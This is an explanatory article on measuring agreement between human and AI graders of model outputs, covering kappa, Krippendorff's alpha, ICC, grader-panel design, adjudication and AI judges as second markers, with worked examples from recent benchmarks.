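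The difference comes from the failed answers. Grader 2 fails only five of the ten strong-model answers that grader 1 fails, but 45 of the 50 from the weaker model. Artstein and Poesio show in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that when one mark is rare, kappa mostly measures whether the graders give it to the same items. This is worth measuring because a grader who passed everything without reading it would also agree with a careful colleague on 90% of the strong model's answers.

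Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*. They had language models check whether medical answers advised the patient to get tests or see a specialist. Two of the models agreed on 97.58% of the answers, but with a kappa of 0.000. Both labelled nearly every answer "no", and they didn't agree on which ones to label "yes".

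### Which statistic suits which marks

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders who sort answers into categories. On a five-point scale, it treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can count near misses as smaller disagreements, and it works with any number of graders and with missing marks. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical marks and measures the share of their variation that comes from the answers. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) compares these measures and several others.

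| Statistic | Marks | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, such as pass or fail | Two |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered grades, such as poor to excellent | Two |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories | Three or more, with equally many marks for every answer |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered grades or numbers | Two or more, with gaps allowed |
| ICC | Numbers, such as scores out of 100 | Two or more |

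Ordinary correlation is a poor substitute for any of these measures because it ignores whether one grader is harsher than another. Some versions of the ICC count a consistent gap between graders' scores as disagreement, and others ignore it. Ignoring it is fine for comparing models that the same graders marked, but not for comparing scores with those in an older paper.

Correcting for chance can reverse which of two tasks has the higher agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-sorting tasks from 14 political science studies and served as the three human coders. On average, two of them agreed on 90% of texts in the commercial issues task and 72% in the gun control task. But alpha, which corrects for chance, was lower for commercial issues (0.37) than for gun control (0.41), because few of the texts in the commercial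 issues task fitted the category.

### Why nobody agrees on what "good" means

Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a scale in 1977 that many medical researchers use. On it, a kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" and 0.80 is about the top of the "substantial" range. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, called a cutoff of 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio called choosing a threshold "little more than a black art" after reviewing a decade of attempts to settle the question for language research.

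Graders can also miss a fixed kappa threshold just because they are marking a better model. If two graders each misjudge a random 5% of answers, their kappa will be about 0.81 for a model that is right half the time and 0.61 for one that is right 90% of the time. As models improve, the kappas on an old benchmark should therefore fall unless its designers add harder questions.

Small samples also make kappa estimates less precise. With 100 answers, the 95% margin of error on the strong model's kappa is about 0.29, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. The margin for the weaker model is only 0.12. James recommends publishing a confidence interval with every agreement figure, which would stop readers from reading too much into a difference like that between 0.55 and 0.65.

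### The reliability of one grader and of an average

An ICC can describe either a single grader's marks or the average of several graders' marks, and the two can be far apart. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100 and reports an ICC of 0.996 for their average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k graders, R, from the reliability of one grader, r:

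R = k·r/(1 + (k − 1)·r)

Solving for r gives 0.996/(9 − 8 × 0.996), or about 0.965 for one grader. That is close to the average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of Tiwari's annotators.

An ICC of 0.965 is remarkably high for marks that cover writing and reasoning as well as facts. The answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, and some were probably passable while others were nonsense. An ICC rises when the answers differ more in quality, so the same nine graders might agree much less about two leading models. Because this was an unusually easy case, the result does not show that one grader is normally enough.

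In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), an AI judge rated 232 research papers several times each, and the ICC of a single rating was low, at 0.417. People could easily show similar agreement on a subjective task, and Mohsin's five graders of financial answers agreed much less. The table shows what the formula predicts for several starting values.

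| One grader | Average of three | Average of nine | Graders needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 36 |
| 0.417 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 4 |
| 0.965 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 1 |

A panel of three, the usual size in language research, is therefore large enough for fairly clear-cut marking but too small for matters of taste. The table also shows how a pilot study can mislead. If nine graders mark a trial batch and the team reports a reliability of 0.87, but only one of them marks the rest, the reliability of that grader's marks is about 0.42.

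The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions but keeps those that all graders share. In the study of research papers, the average of three AI ratings still had a correlation of only 0.204 with the ground truth, and no number of further ratings from the same judge would have corrected its consistent errors.

### More answers or more graders

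A team with a fixed budget has to choose between marking more answers and marking each answer more times. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice using real ratings on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. Each simulated test compared a model that rated items as people had with a model whose ratings had added noise. A test was better if it more reliably identified the model without added noise as the better one.

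Simulations with a fixed total of 2,500 ratings of toxic comments measured accuracy as agreement with the majority vote. The better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulations with one rating for each of 2,500 comments, 70% with five ratings for each of 500, and 65% with ten for each of 250. Measures of the whole spread of opinion usually worked best with more than ten raters per item, and 1,000 ratings in total were often enough. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the work as showing that one, three or five raters are often too few, but this conclusion applies mainly to tests of the spread of opinion.

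The 86% does not support single-grader evaluation, because the simulation drew every rating independently, as if a new person had rated each comment, so harsh and lenient raters cancelled out. When one person marks everything, that person's severity and preferences affect every score. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, changed the simulation to track who had rated what. When the same people rated batches of 20 toxic comments, detecting the better model by accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. For chatbot safety, most measures worked best with 40 to 100 raters per conversation. Nobody has yet tested these recommendations by collecting new ratings. Marking answers against a key should require far fewer graders than judging offensiveness.

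Most comparisons of models involve only a handful of graders, and a rough calculation is more useful for these. Suppose a team can collect 800 readings to compare two models that are each right about 60% of the time. If each grader marks both models, a grader's severity cancels out, as the variance formula for graders implies, but graders can still differ over how far one model leads the other. The table gives the standard error of the lead, in percentage points, when this disagreement has a standard deviation of 3 or 6 points.

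| Design | Graders differ by 3 | Graders differ by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One grader marks 400 questions | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Two graders both mark the same 200 questions | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Two graders mark 200 different questions each | 4.1 | 5.5 |

Double-marking everything beats a single grader only when graders differ by more than about 5 points. Splitting the questions between graders does best in both columns, provided that the same grader marks both models' answers to a question, but it leaves no way to tell how far the graders agree. The sensible compromise is to split most of the questions and have both graders mark the rest, perhaps a fifth of the total.

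### Three evaluators and a 2.5% success rate

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Three evaluators compare an AI's work with a professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.4% agreement on this verdict.

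At launch, however, the best AI agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, so evaluators who rejected nearly everything would have agreed nearly every time. If each evaluator accepted 5% of the work, chance agreement would be 90.5% and the published agreement rate would give a kappa of 0.41. If each accepted 3%, chance agreement would be 94.2% and kappa would be 0.04. The published rate could therefore reflect a fair amount of agreement about which projects succeeded, or almost none.

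This matters little for the headline result, because the evaluators clearly agreed that the agents failed at almost everything, and a few disputed projects wouldn't change that. It matters more for the order of the agents, which depended on a few successes each. Mazeika and colleagues also ranked the agents by having evaluators compare two AIs' work directly. Evaluators agreed on 56.9% of these three-option verdicts, compared with the third expected from guessing. This may well be stronger evidence that they could tell good work from bad than the 94.4% agreement, even though the figure is much lower.

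Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. If evaluators still agreed 94.4% of the time at that rate, kappa would be about 0.79, which most researchers would accept. But agents that succeed more often probably also produce more borderline work, and that month the Scale Labs leaderboard still listed the agreement figure from launch. Benchmark maintainers who report new scores every few months should remeasure agreement each time.

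### Graders who agree and are wrong

Suppose two graders know which model wrote each answer, and both expect Model A to be better than Model B. Each model gives 70 answers that are clearly right, 20 that are clearly wrong and 10 that are doubtful. Both graders pass all of A's doubtful answers and fail all of B's. A therefore scores 80% and B scores 70%, although the models did equally well. The graders agree on all 200 answers, so kappa is 1. Adding a third grader with the same expectation would make the result look more reliable without correcting the bias.

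Artstein and Poesio compare such graders to two witnesses who "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". They also warn against using long-term collaborators to test a set of instructions, because people who know the purpose of the research can agree without following the instructions. A developer's own evaluation team would be collaborators of this kind.

Graders can also apply a bad rubric consistently. If the rubric gives a point for mentioning vitamin C, every grader who follows it literally will give the point to "scurvy has nothing to do with vitamin C". Failing every unclear answer would also raise agreement, but some good answers would fail. James adds that tight deadlines may raise agreement, since hurried people tend to judge superficially.

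A single grader can be consistent without being accurate. Tiwari also had two small, old AI judges score every answer three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other did so for 92%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human average, and the more consistent judge's scores were too high by an average of 23 points out of 100.

Artstein and Poesio's survey includes a proof that "annotator bias" shrinks as the number of annotators grows, where the term means only the difference between two ways of calculating chance agreement. Kappa uses each grader's own pass rate, while Scott's pi, an older statistic, uses the pooled pass rate. If one grader passes 90% of answers and another passes 70%, chance agreement is 66% under kappa and 68% under pi, so the annotator bias is two points. With five graders whose pass rates varied as much,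 it would be half a point. The choice between the two statistics therefore hardly matters for a large panel. But adding graders does not make any of them less harsh, lenient or prejudiced, and Artstein and Poesio say explicitly that the result does not mean more annotators make the marks more reliable. They recommend having more than two because a whole panel is less likely than a pair to share the same odd reading of the instructions.

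### When disagreement is a result

Averaging treats every disagreement as an error around one right mark. There may be no such mark for questions such as whether a joke is offensive or a chatbot's advice is too blunt. If nine graders split 5–4 in favour of one reply and 9–0 in favour of another, a majority vote records both as acceptable, and a developer who sees only that result can't tell which reply nearly half the graders rejected. James suggests publishing the spread of marks along with the agreement figure. When Surge AI's ten raters split evenly over Imagen's llama, the split was more informative than a pass or a fail would have been.

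*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) advises against quoting any success rate without naming the rater. Seven raters, some of them AI models, judged from paper abstracts whether research questions had been answered. One human non-expert had a kappa of 0.17 or less with every other rater. The paper attributes this partly to differences in how sceptical raters were before accepting that a question was "substantially resolved", which the written instructions did not specify.

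This view can excuse careless marking and vague rubrics. If three graders out of nine accept vitamin D as the answer to the scurvy question, they have made an error rather than contributed a valuable perspective. Nakamura and colleagues tested how much disagreement comes from the instructions. In one of their 14 tasks, alpha among the three human coders was about 0.27. They rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha rose to 0.64 when the same texts were sorted again. Having seen the texts before may have raised agreement, but probably not by that much. It seems fair to treat disagreement as legitimate only after someone has tried to remove it by improving the rubric.

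Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the score as a range, counting all the remaining ambiguous items as correct and then as incorrect. In the earlier example of 170 short answers, eight of them doubtful, the score would be 60.6–65.3%. The rival model's 62.9%, with no doubtful answers, falls inside that range, so the marks don't show which model is better.

### Running a second marking

The useful design that requires the least grading is to have a second person mark a random sample. The sample has to be random because a grader who picks the difficult answers will underestimate agreement on the whole test. It also has to contain enough failures. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's recommendation that each category should occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. For the weaker model in the table of kappas, 20 answers would be enough. For the strong model,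 which fails 10% of the time, chance agreement on a failure is 1%, so the sample would need 500. Few teams will double-mark 500 answers, and those that can't should publish the counts as well as kappa.

Evaluators should calculate agreement separately for each model. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, people re-marked 75 of the agents' attempts without seeing the verdicts of a panel of AI judges. They agreed with the panel on 68, or 91%. All seven disagreements concerned models in the two lower tiers, where agreement was 82% and 87%, compared with 100% in the two upper tiers. If disagreements were equally likely for every attempt, all seven would fall in the lower tiers only about 2% of the time. Grading error may therefore vary by tier, which the overall figure does not show.

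Graders must finish marking before they discuss anything. Artstein and Poesio note that marks reached by discussion can't be used to measure agreement, since one persuasive person may have decided them all. Discussion is still worthwhile afterwards because it often reveals that two graders were following different tolerance rules, which the team can then write down.

In adjudication, a third grader settles disagreements between the first two by marking only the disputed answers, preferably without seeing the other marks. Suppose each grader gets a random 10% of right-or-wrong verdicts wrong. The first two will disagree on 18% of answers and make the same mistake on 1%. The adjudicator gets a tenth of the disputed answers wrong, so the final error rate is 2.8%, the same as if all three had marked everything and taken a vote. Adjudication takes 2.18 readings per answer instead of three. But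 the adjudicator never sees the answers on which the first two share a mistake, and on difficult questions those could be far more than 1%.

Calibration answers, whose correct marks are already known, can catch some of these shared mistakes. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents, used most of these methods on published papers. Its 32 annotators first had to score at least 95% on a test of 100 calibration items, and all did. They then worked in pairs, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. A test like this should include many answers that deserve to fail, because if 95 of the 100 deserve a pass, a grader who passes everything will qualify.

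The survey also published its annotators' labels from before adjudication, with 89.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.87 on the main question. These figures may be too high because the team reconstructed labels using a log of disagreements. Where the log had no entry, the team assumed both annotators had chosen the agreed label, so any unlogged disagreement counts as agreement. Saving each annotator's original labels in a separate file would have avoided this with no extra effort.

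Publishing the answers and marks lets strangers add graders later, as Marcus and Davis did with GPT-3. Some benchmarks can't publish everything. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private so that developers can't train on them. In that case readers depend on the written report, which should include:

- how many people marked each answer, and whether each one marked every model
- who they were, how the team trained and paid them, and what they knew about the answers' sources
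- the full rubric, including changes made after marking began
- the counts behind each agreement figure, for each model, with a confidence interval
- whether the figure describes one grader or an average, and marks from before or after discussion
- how the team settled disagreements and how many marks changed as a result

### An AI judge as the second grader

The 14 replicated studies are the best evidence so far on whether an AI judge could replace the second grader. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models and the three human coders sort 100 texts from each study using the same written instructions. In the seven studies where people agreed most, average alpha was 0.61 between people and, excluding the oldest model, 0.47 to 0.64 between people and models. In the other seven, it was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models. So these models agreed with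 people about as well as people agreed with each other. A group of 165 paid online workers consistently agreed less with the three coders than the models did.

There are several reasons not to apply this directly to grading. The coders were doctoral students who were not trained on the individual tasks and did not confer, and Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5 helped to write the instructions and was also one of the 13 models tested, although the main findings held in three studies that used their original instructions. Most importantly, the texts were speeches and documents written by people, whereas a model that grades chatbot answers may be given its own writing, or answers containing mistakes it would make itself.

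The models also tended to have trouble with the same texts as people. In the studies with higher agreement, they matched the third coder 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% when those two disagreed. This makes an AI judge good at finding ambiguous answers but less good at catching a misreading that seems natural to everyone, and agreement between a person and an AI judge doesn't prove that either is right.

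The choice of judge matters too. Liu and colleagues used three judges, all small models even for 2025, and found an average kappa of only 0.118 among them. Depending on the judge, they could reach opposite and statistically significant conclusions about the same set of answers. They recommend using several judges and publishing how far the judges agree. Current models are far better, but following this advice takes little effort.

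In a practical arrangement, the human grader marks everything first and locks the marks. Two or three AI judges from companies whose models aren't in the test then mark the same unlabelled answers, and a person rereads any answer on which a judge disagrees. The grader should keep both the original and revised marks so that others can check whether the grader gave way to the judges every time, which would leave the marking to them.

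Some teams do the reverse and have an AI judge mark everything while people check a sample. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) covers how to choose which answers to check when an expert's time is expensive, such as oncologists at up to $500 an hour. The method draws 20 random samples and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Compared with a single random sample, this reduced the error in estimating the judge's agreement with people by an average of 18.7%. The method depends on AI models disagreeing with each other in roughly the way that people disagree with the judge. If the models all share a blind spot, the method does not favor samples that include it.

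### Marking with no helper

*Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that researchers rarely report how far annotators agree with themselves, although its own annotators gave inconsistent responses in all four tasks it tried. A grader with no colleague available can mark everything twice, some weeks apart and in a new random order, and then decide the changed answers with a third reading. For purely random errors, this works as well as adjudication by another person and would cut a 10% error rate to 2.8%. It does not change how harsh or lenient the grader is, or correct a fact the grader has always had wrong.

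A few published sets of answers come with expert marks, and a lone grader can mark some of those answers before marking new ones. If the experts passed 80% of them and the grader passes 65%, the grader is stricter and can report this next to the score. The comparison is only useful if the published answers resemble the new ones and the grader hasn't seen the experts' marks beforehand.

A lone grader can also include a "doubtful" category on the marking sheet, like the "unknown" grade in the FACTS benchmark, report the score as a range, and put the doubtful answers at the top of the published file. Readers who want to challenge the result will then know where to start, and a specialist who would refuse to mark 170 answers may be willing to mark the eight doubtful ones.
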